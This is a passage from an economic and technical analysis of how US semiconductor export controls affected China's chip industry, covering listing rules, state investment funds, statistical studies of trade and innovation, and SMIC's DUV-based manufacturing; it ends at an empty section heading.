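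Officials widened access again in 2026. On 17 June the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, extended the fifth standard to developers of large AI models and promised support for listings in quantum technology, biomanufacturing and robotics. Shanghai's city government followed with a plan on 23 July, according to Nurmamat (2026) in the South China Morning Post. The city wants to encourage government-backed funds, private investors and the investment arms of state-owned enterprises to pool money in funds dedicated to "choke point" technologies. It also plans review guidelines that would help companies in AI and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and air taxis) list before they make a profit.

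These 2026 measures came too late to explain Morgan Stanley's figures. Reviews in Shanghai and Shenzhen took about six months on average, so a company that applied under the June rules could hardly have listed before TechRadar published its story in September. The June change was also meant for AI model developers, which do not make chip inputs. The 2025 reopening is the change that could have affected the bank's percentages.

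### How officials could have changed the mix

Slightly favouring companies that worked on chokepoints would have been enough to raise their share of new listings. In mid-2023, as approvals slowed, 159 companies were waiting to join the STAR Market. If 9% of them worked on chokepoints, about the same share as among the 2022 listings, the queue held about 14 such companies. Only 33 companies listed in 2024 and 2025 combined, so admitting seven of the 14 would have raised the chokepoint share to 21%, even if nobody had founded a new company and no company had changed its research.

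There is good evidence that officials preferred this type of company. An investment banker told 证券时报 that reviewers had moved from checking whether profits met the standard to judging the quality of an applicant's technology and how certain its growth was. Deloitte's outlook for 2026 predicted that companies in industries the state had prioritized would "enjoy greater advantages" in listing. Bankers and accountants sell advice on getting approved, so they have reason to follow reviewers' preferences closely, but also to sound optimistic about new listings.

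Semiconductor companies were not guaranteed approval to list. Beijing Tongmei, which makes crystal wafers for some specialised chips, was one of four companies whose applications ended at the registration stage in the first nine months of 2026. Its case may be unusual because its parent, AXT, is American.

Chip companies were also prominent on the STAR board before officials could have reacted to the October 2022 controls. In mid-2023, nearly 20% of the board's companies were chip companies, and about nine in ten of all its companies had listed by the end of 2022. Unless chip companies dominated the listings of early 2023, their share before the controls was also close to 20%. Two of the five largest STAR offerings of 2022 were by chip designers, Hygon and ASR Microelectronics.

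The chip industry's share of the money has grown more clearly. It took nearly half of the board's proceeds in the first half of 2023. In the first nine months of 2026, three companies took 74%: CXMT, the AI chip designer Enflame and the packaging company SJ Semiconductor. But much of the 2023 money went to foundries such as Hua Hong and Nexchip, which mainly use older processes that the US controls largely did not restrict. Large chip offerings are therefore not always attempts to replace something Washington has restricted.

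### State money before the main controls

China's government was funding import substitution in chips long before the STAR Market existed. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the integrated circuit industry. They called for China to mass-produce chips at 16 or 14 nm, and for its equipment and materials makers to win international customers, by 2020. Some of today's chokepoints were therefore already government targets four years before the ZTE ban.

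The guidelines led to the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies supplied most of its capital, in three rounds:

| Round | Size (billion yuan) | Most recent major US step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 138.7 | None of the present controls |
| October 2019 | 204.2 | Huawei added to the Entity List, May 2019 |
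| May 2024 | 344.0 | Country-wide rules widened, October 2023 |

The first round went mostly to factories, while the second focused more on equipment and materials. The three rounds total 687 billion yuan, more than the 552 billion that companies raised by listing on the STAR Market between January 2022 and September 2026. Provinces and cities also set up their own chip funds.

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the State Council issued in May 2015, added targets for localisation, the replacement of foreign suppliers by domestic ones. China was to make 40% of its core components and key materials by 2020, and 70% by 2025. The plan covered ten industries, from chips and robots to ships and medical devices. US officials later said that one purpose of the controls was to counter China's drive for self-sufficiency, so the controls were partly a response to Chinese industrial policy.

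Given these dates, the controls cannot have started the spending, but they may have increased it. The Big Fund's second round was 47% larger than its first, and its third was 68% larger than its second. Both increases followed major US restrictions. However, chip factories had become more expensive and China's industry had grown, so the fund might have expanded anyway. It was also already planning its second round before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List.

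A company that lists in 2026 may have received its first state investment eight or ten years earlier. About 90% of STAR companies had received venture capital before they listed, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Seven Years of the STAR Market* (2025), and government funds are among the largest investors in Chinese venture capital. Listing rules also affect these early investments, because venture funds need a way to sell their stakes. Funds can back more loss-making chip companies if they expect regulators to let them list. A change in the rules can therefore increase both the number of companies working on a chokepoint and the share that lists.

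### CXMT's share offering

These influences combine at CXMT. The city of Hefei helped pay for the company's founding in 2016, before the ZTE ban. CXMT's main shareholders include investment companies owned by Hefei and its province, Anhui, as well as the second round of the Big Fund.

CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan to upgrade its production lines, improve its DRAM technology and fund longer-term research, according to its prospectus. Global Times reported that CXMT also said the offering would help Chinese suppliers of design software, materials and equipment. That would make CXMT a customer of firms working on chokepoints, and it may be such a firm itself.

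CXMT raised far more than it had planned. It sold 6.688 billion shares, about 10% of the company, at 8.66 yuan each, for 57.9 billion yuan. An option to sell extra shares brought the total to 66.6 billion yuan, or about $9.8 billion. This was the largest offering in the STAR Market's history, ahead of the 53.2 billion yuan that SMIC raised in 2020 (Liu, 2026, *CXMT surges 472% on debut to become most valuable mainland China-listed firm*). It also accounted for 63% of the money raised there in the first nine months of 2026. The other 18 companies raised an average of about 2.2 billion yuan each, close to the 2022 average.

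Before the listing, investors worried that such a large offering would pull money out of other technology shares. A similar concern had led the CSRC to slow IPOs in 2023. This time the CSRC met brokers, fund managers and listed companies, promised to strengthen the market's stability, and let trading begin on 27 July. The shares opened at 49.50 yuan, valuing the company at 3.31 trillion yuan.

By then CXMT hardly needed the money. In the first half of 2026 it earned a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan on revenue of 150.3 billion, after a loss a year earlier, 北京商报 reported. That profit was larger than the whole offering. Global AI-driven demand for memory had made the company rich and would have made the listing attractive under almost any rules. State investors probably mattered more in the preceding decade, when CXMT was building factories and losing money.

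The controls may have helped CXMT by making Chinese customers and officials more anxious to have a domestic supplier, but the memory boom better explains the timing of its offering.

### Whether the controls changed the rules

US export controls may have worked partly through Chinese policy, by persuading Beijing to open the STAR Market to more chip companies and to enlarge the Big Fund. If so, comparing only companies under identical listing rules would miss that part of the controls' effect. But crediting the controls with every rule change would overstate their effect, because Beijing also changes listing rules to support share prices or carry out its own plans.

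Several facts support the idea that the export controls acted through listing rules and state money. Shanghai's plan for chokepoint funds mentions closing gaps in supply chains, the reviewers referred directly to the American rules in their questions, and the Big Fund's last two rounds followed major restrictions. Zhang also observes that the STAR Market lists many companies that Beijing counts on to end its dependence on technologies Washington wants to restrict.

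The timing of the listing rules fits the export-control explanation less well. The CSRC stopped admitting companies under the fifth standard eight months after the October 2022 controls, and slowed IPOs generally two months after that. If the controls had been the main influence, it would have been more likely to make listing easier for chip companies then. It seems to have put the stock market first and returned to technology policy once conditions improved. The chip controls also did not create the case for supporting some of the other industries now favoured. The CSRC's favoured industries include biomanufacturing, and Shanghai also wants listings from companies working on nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces.

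Hong Kong provides a partial test of whether listing rules explain the surge, because it has its own rules, although mainland companies must still file with the CSRC before listing there. Thirteen companies listed under its rules for specialist technology firms in the first half of 2026, up from none a year earlier, according to KPMG. The AI chip designer Biren and the chip companies Montage and GigaDevice each raised more than HK$5 billion there. The STAR Market's rules cannot account for Hong Kong's surge. Investors' enthusiasm for AI probably explains at least part of it, and would have lifted chip listings in Shanghai too.

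The Shanghai Stock Exchange's own files would provide a better test, because it publishes applicants' prospectuses and the progress of each application, including withdrawn ones. Researchers could classify every applicant since 2019 by product and compare applications with listings. If the chokepoint share rose among applicants before the 2025 reopening, more such companies were coming forward, whereas a rise only among those admitted would mean that officials were choosing differently. The roughly 70 companies that left the queue between the end of 2023 and March 2025 would be especially informative.

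Review times could help show whether the controls influenced the officials' choices. If reviews sped up after October 2022 for makers of restricted products but not for makers of unrestricted ones, reviewers were probably responding to the controls. If reviews sped up for both groups together in 2025, a general preference for technology companies would be the simpler explanation. The CSRC's internal drafts could show what its officials intended, but the drafts are not public.

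The Big Fund's investments allow a similar comparison over a longer period, because the first round began several years before the ZTE ban. If the fund moved money into particular inputs soon after Washington restricted them, the controls probably influenced its choices. If it kept to the priorities of the 2014 guidelines, the controls probably changed little except perhaps how much it had to spend.

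## Statistical studies of firms and trade

Economists can learn more about the effect of the controls by comparing restricted inputs with unrestricted ones, before and after a US rule, than by counting listings. They have used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study trade in chips and chipmaking equipment, American companies that lost Chinese customers, and Chinese companies that lost American suppliers. Their results suggest that US restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, and probably towards more research, but also made many of the targeted companies smaller.

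### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose US sales to China of a controlled product fall from 100 to 60 after a rule takes effect. The rule may not have caused the whole drop, because Chinese demand may have weakened at the same time. An economist therefore looks for a similar product that the rule did not cover. If US sales of that product fell from 100 to 90, the economist assumes that sales of the controlled product would also have fallen by 10 without the rule:

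effect = (controlled after − controlled before) − (uncontrolled after − uncontrolled before)

= (60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30.

Trade economists usually express this effect as a proportion. Sales of the controlled product would have been 90 without the rule, so the rule cut them by a third, to 60.

The estimate is right only if sales of both products would have moved alike without the rule. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether sales moved alike before the rule. A match is reassuring, but something else may still have affected one product at the same time as the rule.

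Stockpiling can distort the estimate, since Chinese buyers often had months of warning. If they expect the rule and buy 20 units early, sales of the controlled product are 120 before the rule and 40 after it. The estimated effect is then −70, more than twice the true effect. Buyers may also take the first rule as a sign that a stricter one is coming and rush to buy after it takes effect, in which case the rule will seem to have increased sales.

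Subsidies are harder to account for. Beijing has good reason to subsidise the products that Washington restricts, so a simple comparison would attribute the subsidies' effects to the US rule. Some of that attribution would be correct if the rule prompted the subsidies, but the method can't measure how much.

The uncontrolled product may also respond to the controls. Suppose Chinese suppliers' share of the market for etching tools, which the US restricts, rises from 10% to 20%. Chinese fabs fear that photomasks will be restricted next, so they buy more of those at home too, and the domestic share rises from 10% to 16%. The controls caused both increases, so their true effect on etching tools is 10 percentage points, but the formula gives only 4.

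### Trade in chips and equipment

*Throwing sand in the chips* (2026), by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the method to monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. The data run from January 2017 to August 2024, with slightly shorter series for three of the Asian exporters. They cover 32 customs codes, of which 17 are for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and other finished components, and two for wafers.

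They looked at four US rules, from June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, that applied to buyers throughout China. They left out Entity List additions. The last two rules each covered products in 11 of the chip codes and five of the equipment codes. None of the four covered wafers.

Their comparison has an extra step, because world demand for a controlled product may change for reasons unrelated to China. In the example above, suppose that US sales to other countries fell from 100 to 95 for the controlled product and stayed at 100 for the uncontrolled one. Demand for the controlled product has then weakened by 5 elsewhere too, so the estimated effect of the rule shrinks from −30 to −25. Bonnet and colleagues made this adjustment for every exporting country, with these results:

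| Exports to China of controlled products | All trade flows | Continuing flows only |
|---|---|---|
| US chips | −21.6% | −36.1% |
| US equipment | No clear change | No clear change |
| Other countries' chips | No clear change | No clear change |
| Other countries' equipment | +66.2% | +22.7% |

The researchers prefer the figures for all trade flows, which include months with no sales and give large flows more weight. However, the statistical evidence for one of these figures, the 21.6% fall in US chip exports, is not very strong. If the rules had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in twenty.

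Customs data also record where a product was shipped from rather than which company sold it. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so a lost Nvidia sale may reduce Taiwan's recorded exports instead of America's. Taiwan was the only other exporter whose sales to China clearly fell for both chips (by 25.8%) and equipment (by 37.7%). Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry and to the foreign direct product rule. For the six non-US exporters together, chip sales rose slightly in the first months after a rule and then fell. By the tenth month they were about 36% lower than expected from the comparison group.

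The increase in equipment sales to China by other countries was worth about $11.45 billion a year. Exports from the EU rose by 139%, from Singapore by 94% and from Japan by 65%. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that Chinese companies turned to suppliers who could still sell to them. Replacing American machines can't be the whole explanation, because US equipment sales did not measurably fall. China must have been buying more equipment overall, either for new fabs or as a stockpile.

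The timing suggests that stockpiling was important. Bonnet and colleagues associate the October 2022 rule with a 28% rise in other countries' equipment exports and the November 2023 rule with a 74% rise. Between the two rules, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls, which gave Chinese fabs reason to fear that they would lose these suppliers too. The researchers also point to the wider scope of the November 2023 rule, but they count as part of it the controls on high-bandwidth memory and the roughly 140 Entity List additions. BIS issued those in December 2024, after the study's data end, so fear of losing the remaining suppliers is the better explanation.

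Chinese industrial policy probably also accounts for some of the rise. When the researchers allowed for changes in Chinese demand for each group of closely related products, the estimated increase in other countries' equipment exports fell from 66% to about 37%. Much of the original estimate may therefore reflect China's growing demand for chipmaking equipment in general. Even this stricter test would not account for a subsidy aimed at exactly the machines that Washington had restricted.

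A more basic limitation is that a single customs code covers nearly all machines for making chips, from an old etching tool to an advanced lithography scanner. If American companies lost sales of advanced tools but sold more older ones, the total might not change. This could be why the study finds no fall in US equipment exports.

For the same reason, the researchers' conversion of their results into taxes is easy to misread. Assuming that exports fall by 5% for each 1% of added cost, they calculate that the controls reduced US chip exports as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would have. The rate is low because it averages ordinary chips, which anyone could still sell, with a few advanced ones that no one could. It does not mean that a Chinese AI company could have got round the ban on Nvidia's H100 by paying 7% more.

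In an earlier study, Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched the US control list to finer, ten-digit product codes and compared US exports to China with those to other countries between 2017 and 2021. They found no evidence of the effect they had expected. The two studies are compatible, since Bonnet and colleagues trace the rise in equipment sales to the rules of October 2022 and November 2023, which came after that period.

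Bonnet and colleagues also looked at production in China, though without a comparison group. China's share of world chip output dipped slightly after the last two rules, but rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023. They think the rise came from new fabs that Beijing had supported for years. Chinese exports of the affected chips fell by about 18% relative to related products, which they interpret as a sign that Chinese customers were using the extra output. Weaker foreign demand for Chinese chips would also reduce exports. The production figures combine all types of chip, and a country can greatly increase its output of simple chips for cars and appliances without being able to make an advanced processor.

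The researchers reissued the paper in May 2026 as *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, with the same two main findings. Neither finding is evidence that Chinese toolmakers replaced foreign ones. If anything, the rise in equipment imports suggests that many fabs preferred European or Japanese machines to Chinese ones while they could still get them.

### American suppliers and their Chinese customers

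*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined how American suppliers fared after BIS put their Chinese customers on a restricted list. It compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. It covered the Entity List and two smaller BIS lists, and used a commercial database of suppliers and customers to find 92 restricted Chinese companies with American suppliers.

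The suppliers went further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and began 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. They may have worried that these customers would resell their products to listed companies, or would soon be listed themselves. Because the restrictions also hurt unlisted Chinese companies, studies that use those companies as an unaffected comparison group will tend to underestimate the effects of a listing.

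Affected suppliers did not replace the lost business with customers elsewhere. Their share prices fell about 2.5% relative to what market movements would have predicted, mostly within days of the announcement. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the 156 suppliers in that part of the study lost about $130 billion in total. Revenue fell 8.6% and employment fell 7.1%, but there was no robust change in investment in buildings and equipment. The estimated effects on revenue and employment may be slightly too large, because the researchers dropped 16 of 145 cases in which a Chinese customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. They report similar but noisier results when they include those cases.

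The study's findings on Chinese companies are some of the most direct statistical evidence for the incentive effect. After a listing, restricted Chinese companies ended more relationships with American suppliers than similar unrestricted companies did, and formed more new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers barely changed, so the Chinese share rose. Their existing suppliers in other countries, especially US allies, also earned more revenue. Crosignani and colleagues kept these conclusions in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, their February 2025 revision of the study.

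However, the database counts relationships rather than purchases, so a new Chinese supplier of cardboard boxes counts as much as a new supplier of etching tools. Its data come from company filings, websites and news reports, and a Chinese company under US restrictions has reason to publicise its domestic suppliers and keep quiet about any remaining American ones. Most of the restricted companies were in telecoms, transport and electronics, so the result may not apply equally to fabs, whose inputs are much harder to replace.

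Investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, found that when companies were newly placed under US export restrictions, shares in their Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48% relative to the market, while shares in their American suppliers fell by 2.93%. Higher share prices would have made it easier for Chinese suppliers to raise money, and may have helped some go public.

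### Research and patents in China

The most careful evidence that US controls increase Chinese innovation comes from a study of a rule much older than the present ones. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain products with military uses. The draft rule covered products in 77 customs codes, but BIS dropped 18 of the codes after public comments and a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had been importing the controlled products with companies that had been importing only the dropped ones. It follows both groups from 2001 to 2013.

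This comparison is better than most because US officials had considered controlling both sets of products, but the choice between them was not random. BIS decided which products to drop based on their military uses, how much of each the United States exported, and whether China could buy them elsewhere. The products it kept were therefore probably harder to replace, and may have mattered more to Beijing. The researchers adjusted for differences between counties in each year. This should remove the effect of local subsidies available to every company in a county, but not the effect of national programmes aimed at military technology.

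The rule cut affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% of their earlier average, relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. They also applied for more patents in unrelated fields, which suggests that some of them changed their products instead of trying to copy the missing input.

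The effect on Chinese suppliers is even more relevant to chokepoints. Liu and colleagues identified Chinese companies that already sold the controlled products to affected importers. These suppliers' applications for related patents more than quadrupled, while their other patents did not clearly increase. They had probably filed very few related patents before, since the chance that a supplier filed any in a given year rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Still, the pattern fits what one would expect if importers that lost a foreign supplier turned to domestic ones, giving them the customers they needed to improve.

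The 2007 rule encouraged domestic suppliers more clearly than the recent equipment controls did, possibly because Chinese importers in 2007 could not easily buy the same products elsewhere. In 2023, Chinese fabs could still buy large numbers of machines from Europe and Japan. If this explanation is right, controls that the US and its allies adopt together will deprive China of more technology and push it harder to develop its own.

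Studies disagree about whether being put on the Entity List increases a company's research spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and reports that listing increased both patent applications and research spending. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026) covers 2015 to 2022 and matches restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones. It finds no increase in research spending, even relative to company size, although the restricted companies' total assets shrank. The periods overlap heavily, so the choice of comparison companies is a likely reason for the conflict. BIS tends to restrict technologically ambitious companies, whose research budgets would probably have grown faster than average anyway, and matching is meant to account for this.

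Patent counts are also a poor measure of technical progress in China, where local governments have long paid companies to apply for patents. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) therefore measures patent quality as well, based on how often the patent office granted applications quickly. This measure is imperfect, since examiners may take longer over applications in unfamiliar fields. The study covers 2,891 publicly traded Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023 and finds that restricted companies filed more patent applications, but that the quality of their patents fell.

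The decline in quality was concentrated in state-owned companies and in technologies that Chinese industrial policy did not favour. Chips are among the favoured technologies, so companies working on chokepoints may have largely avoided the decline. The paper also finds that restricted companies drew on a narrower range of knowledge, which makes sense if they had lost access to foreign components and expertise.

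*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that US sanctions reduced the number as well as the quality of targeted companies' patents, mainly because the companies collaborated less with American inventors. The study used an international patent database, whereas *Trading Quality for Quantity?* relies on Chinese patent records. The two findings may both be right, since a company could file more patents at home and fewer with American partners. The World Bank study also found that the damage was smaller for companies that already had many patents and in sectors where China was technologically closer to the United States. On that evidence, controls should hold China back most where it is furthest behind, as in lithography, and least where a Chinese product is already nearly good enough.

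The studies also differ on which companies responded most. In 2007 private companies did most of the extra research. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, which examines the Entity List, state-owned companies led the increase in innovation among the restricted companies' Chinese suppliers and competitors. The state's role may have grown because Beijing now spends far more on replacing imports. Beijing may also follow Washington's choices when deciding which companies to support. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites research which found that US sanctions made Chinese subsidies more effective by signalling which companies deserved support, making it easier for those companies to raise money.

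### Sales, jobs and assets

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, economists at the American research organisation MITRE, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it, or not yet on it. They found that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, and that most of the effects lasted. Listing had no clear effect on solvency, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts, and the typical listed company stayed in business.

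The 58% fall is striking because governments often compensate companies for sanctions. Albertson and colleagues cite a study of Russia after 2014, which found that sanctioned companies' revenue and capital increased as the government gave them more subsidies, contracts and loans. Chinese support evidently did not offset the losses of most companies in their sample.

These figures also give a rough estimate of productivity. If revenue falls to 42% of its expected level and employment to 67%, revenue per worker falls to about 63% (0.42 ÷ 0.67). The estimate combines two separate averages, and revenue per worker also depends on prices and on what a company buys from suppliers. But it shows how a company could spend more on research and file more patents while using its staff and equipment less productively.

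There are several reasons to be careful with the MITRE results. The 149 companies are only about an eighth of the 1,227 Chinese organisations that the researchers found on the Entity List, because most of the others had too little financial data. The companies in the sample were also fairly small, averaging about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) in revenue and fewer than 650 employees before they were put on the list, so the results may not apply to giants such as Huawei and SMIC. The sample also covers many industries besides chips.

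Some of the lost revenue may also have moved to other companies. A listed company can set up a new company and transfer its business there, and the researchers cannot systematically track such transfers in their data. The listed company's accounts would then show a collapse in sales even though the same people were making the same products under another name. Such transfers could explain part of the 58%, but hardly all of it unless they were very common.

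The study also does not cover the most recent controls. The researchers required at least three years of data after each listing, so the listed companies in their sample must have been added to the Entity List by about 2022. Most of them were responding to restrictions on named companies, not the later limits on what anyone in China could buy.

### Gains for suppliers and losses for their customers

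The evidence of harm and the evidence of extra innovation partly concern different companies. A chipmaker on the Entity List may lose sales because it can't get foreign inputs, while a Chinese company that makes one of those inputs gains a customer. Crosignani and colleagues' supplier data and the patents that Liu and colleagues studied both fit this pattern. The companies working on chokepoints are mostly suppliers of this kind, so the controls could have helped them while harming the industry they sell to.

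However, suppliers can gain less from a customer that is shrinking. If a listed company's purchases fell by 58% along with its revenue, Chinese suppliers would need about 2.4 times their previous share of those purchases (1 ÷ 0.42) to sell as much as before. Their sales could therefore fall even as their share rose. In chips, government spending on new fabs probably prevented this by keeping demand for equipment high, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of US controls from that of Chinese policy.

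The studies agree most that American companies lost Chinese customers, who turned to suppliers in China and other countries. The evidence that the controls increased research is good for the 2007 rule but mixed for the Entity List. The evidence on quality is thinner and mostly negative, and the accounts of listed companies point to a heavy cost.

Studies of this kind cannot measure the total effect of the controls on China's chip industry. Difference-in-differences measures how much more the restricted companies or products changed than the unrestricted ones, so it misses anything that affected both groups equally. If the ZTE ban and the October 2022 rules frightened every Chinese fab into looking for domestic suppliers, or persuaded Beijing to enlarge the Big Fund for the whole industry, the method would not count that change as an effect of the controls. The incentive effect may therefore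 be larger than these studies suggest. The deprivation effect may also be larger, since a shortage of advanced processors can slow companies that Washington never listed.

The data also do not show whether a chokepoint has eased. A patent, for instance, does not show whether a fab can use the invention. Judging a Chinese etching tool requires knowing which process it can handle, how often it breaks down and how many of the resulting chips work. Chipmakers rarely publish such figures.

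## Production evidence: which chokepoints have narrowed

Chinese companies have progressed furthest in etching, deposition and cleaning tools, in ordinary memory, and in the design of AI processors. They remain weakest in lithography and high-bandwidth memory. Much of the evidence comes from market estimates and laboratories that buy Chinese phones and cut open their chips. In *Are US export controls on tech failing?*, an article for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Clague (2026) argues that the controls have made Chinese industry more secretive and its progress harder to judge.

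Announcements are a poor guide to what factories can make. In April 2026 the Shanghai start-up Dishan Technology reported significant progress on a 2 nm AI chip, which would be several generations ahead of anything Chinese foundries produce. Dishan had not yet sent a finished design to a factory and planned to sell the chip from late 2028 or 2029, according to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce warned that Dishan might struggle to find a Chinese foundry that could make the chip.

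### Etching, deposition and cleaning tools

Chinese toolmakers held 10–15% of their home market for chipmaking equipment before the United States and its allies tightened export controls. That estimate comes from *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Chinese share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above Beijing's target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, Chinese firms now supply 40% of the market.

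CSIS thinks these gains probably come from tools for older processes. Its clearest example is the Beijing toolmaker Naura, which reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. These furnaces grow insulating films on wafers and drive small amounts of other elements into the silicon. A fab that buys most of its furnaces from one Chinese company could probably manage without foreign ones. The 40% figure for etching and deposition is harder to interpret because it covers both simple and difficult tools. A fab may buy Chinese machines for its easy steps and still need American ones for the few steps that determine whether an advanced chip works.

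TrendForce analyst Joanne Chiang told Electronics360 that Chinese tools for etching, deposition and cleaning had gained the most ground in Chinese fabs, though the extent varied greatly between fabs. Chiang expects fabs to test the reliability of domestic tools in live production and slowly improve their yields over the next five years.

Government rules account for some of the increase. According to Chiang, Chinese authorities now grant a construction licence for a new fab only if it plans to use a minimum share of domestic equipment. In 2018, Chinese buyers' reluctance to use domestic tools was one of the main obstacles for suppliers, and this requirement overrides it. The domestic share can therefore rise before the tools are as good as foreign ones. The tools may then improve because fabs are using them, which is how the incentive effect is supposed to work, but the pressure to use them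 comes from the Chinese government as well as from US export controls.

Chinese companies have replaced foreign chips most visibly among older types, where US controls are lightest. China now has about half of the world's capacity to make these chips, and CSIS reports that its capacity grew four times as fast as global demand between 2014 and 2025. If the controls worked only by cutting off supplies, Chinese companies should have replaced advanced chips the most. CSIS suggests that buyers of older chips are protecting themselves against future controls, obeying government instructions, and responding to better Chinese products. Only the first reason depends on US policy.

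Domestically produced chips met only about 30% of China's demand in 2025, against an official target of 70%. CSIS says Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls arrived, but the broad rules only took effect that October, so they can't explain much of the full-year decline.

### How DUV machines print finer features

Without EUV, a Chinese fab has to make advanced chips with DUV machines whose light is too coarse to print the smallest features directly. The limit is usually given as a pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. For a single exposure, the smallest pitch is

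2 × k₁ × λ / NA = 2 × 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 80 nm.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and it reaches 1.35 in immersion machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k₁ depends on process quality. It cannot go below 0.25, and about 0.28 is realistic in production.

A fab can get below 80 nm by splitting a pattern across two photomasks. It exposes and etches every second line, then applies fresh photoresist and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or some lines will touch and others will be too far apart.

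Another method, self-aligned double patterning, avoids much of this alignment problem:

1. The fab prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a narrow wall on each side of every line.
4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Each line leaves two walls behind, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
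5. The fab cuts away unwanted sections with further exposures, then uses the remaining walls as a stencil for the layer beneath.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first walls as the new temporary lines, to halve the pitch again. It moves much of the work from lithography machines to deposition and etching tools, so China's progress with those tools partly makes up for its weakness in lithography.

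Each additional pass makes a wafer more expensive and more likely to be spoiled. Suppose a chip has 12 critical layers and each pass succeeds 98% of the time. With one pass per layer, about 78% of the chips survive (0.98¹²). With two passes the figure is 62%, and with three it is 48%. Each working chip therefore costs more, because the fab spends more on each wafer and gets fewer working chips from it.

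### What SMIC makes without EUV

SMIC was already shipping 7 nm chips made with DUV machines in mid-2022, a few months before the October rules, so those rules cannot have prompted the first Chinese 7 nm chips. Earlier restrictions may have, since SMIC lost access to EUV machines in 2019 and was added to the Entity List in 2020.

SMIC's best process in volume production is now N+3, which Huawei uses for the Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights identified the process by cutting open a chip from Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 is several generations old, but TSMC could use the best Western equipment for it.

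SMIC fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, but this requires more complicated patterning. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors, are about 32 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm and halves the pitch twice. The lowest layer of wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm and also appears to need quadruple patterning, while TSMC can make the corresponding layer with double patterning.

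SMIC's process as a whole is well behind Intel's, with 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of Intel 18A, even though its 32.5 nm pitch is finer than the 36 nm Intel uses for the same layer of its latest laptop processors. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as an improved 7 nm process that is still significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

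The gap in measured performance is wider. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phone processors of three years earlier. On one test, one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of this difference comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

Huawei's flagship phone chip of 2020, the Kirin 9000, was made on TSMC's 5 nm process, and Huawei was one of that process's first customers. US rules ended its access late that year. Five years later, Huawei was selling flagship phones with processors made on a less advanced process. The controls had a deprivation effect, since Huawei spent years trying to regain its earlier position, and an incentive effect, since SMIC gained its most important customer for advanced chips.

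Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor to SMIC's N+3 process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV, but it would need quadruple patterning on more layers and leave less margin for error. They also report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group on the government's instructions. If Hua Hong masters these processes, controls aimed at SMIC alone will matter less.

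### How many chips the DUV machines could print

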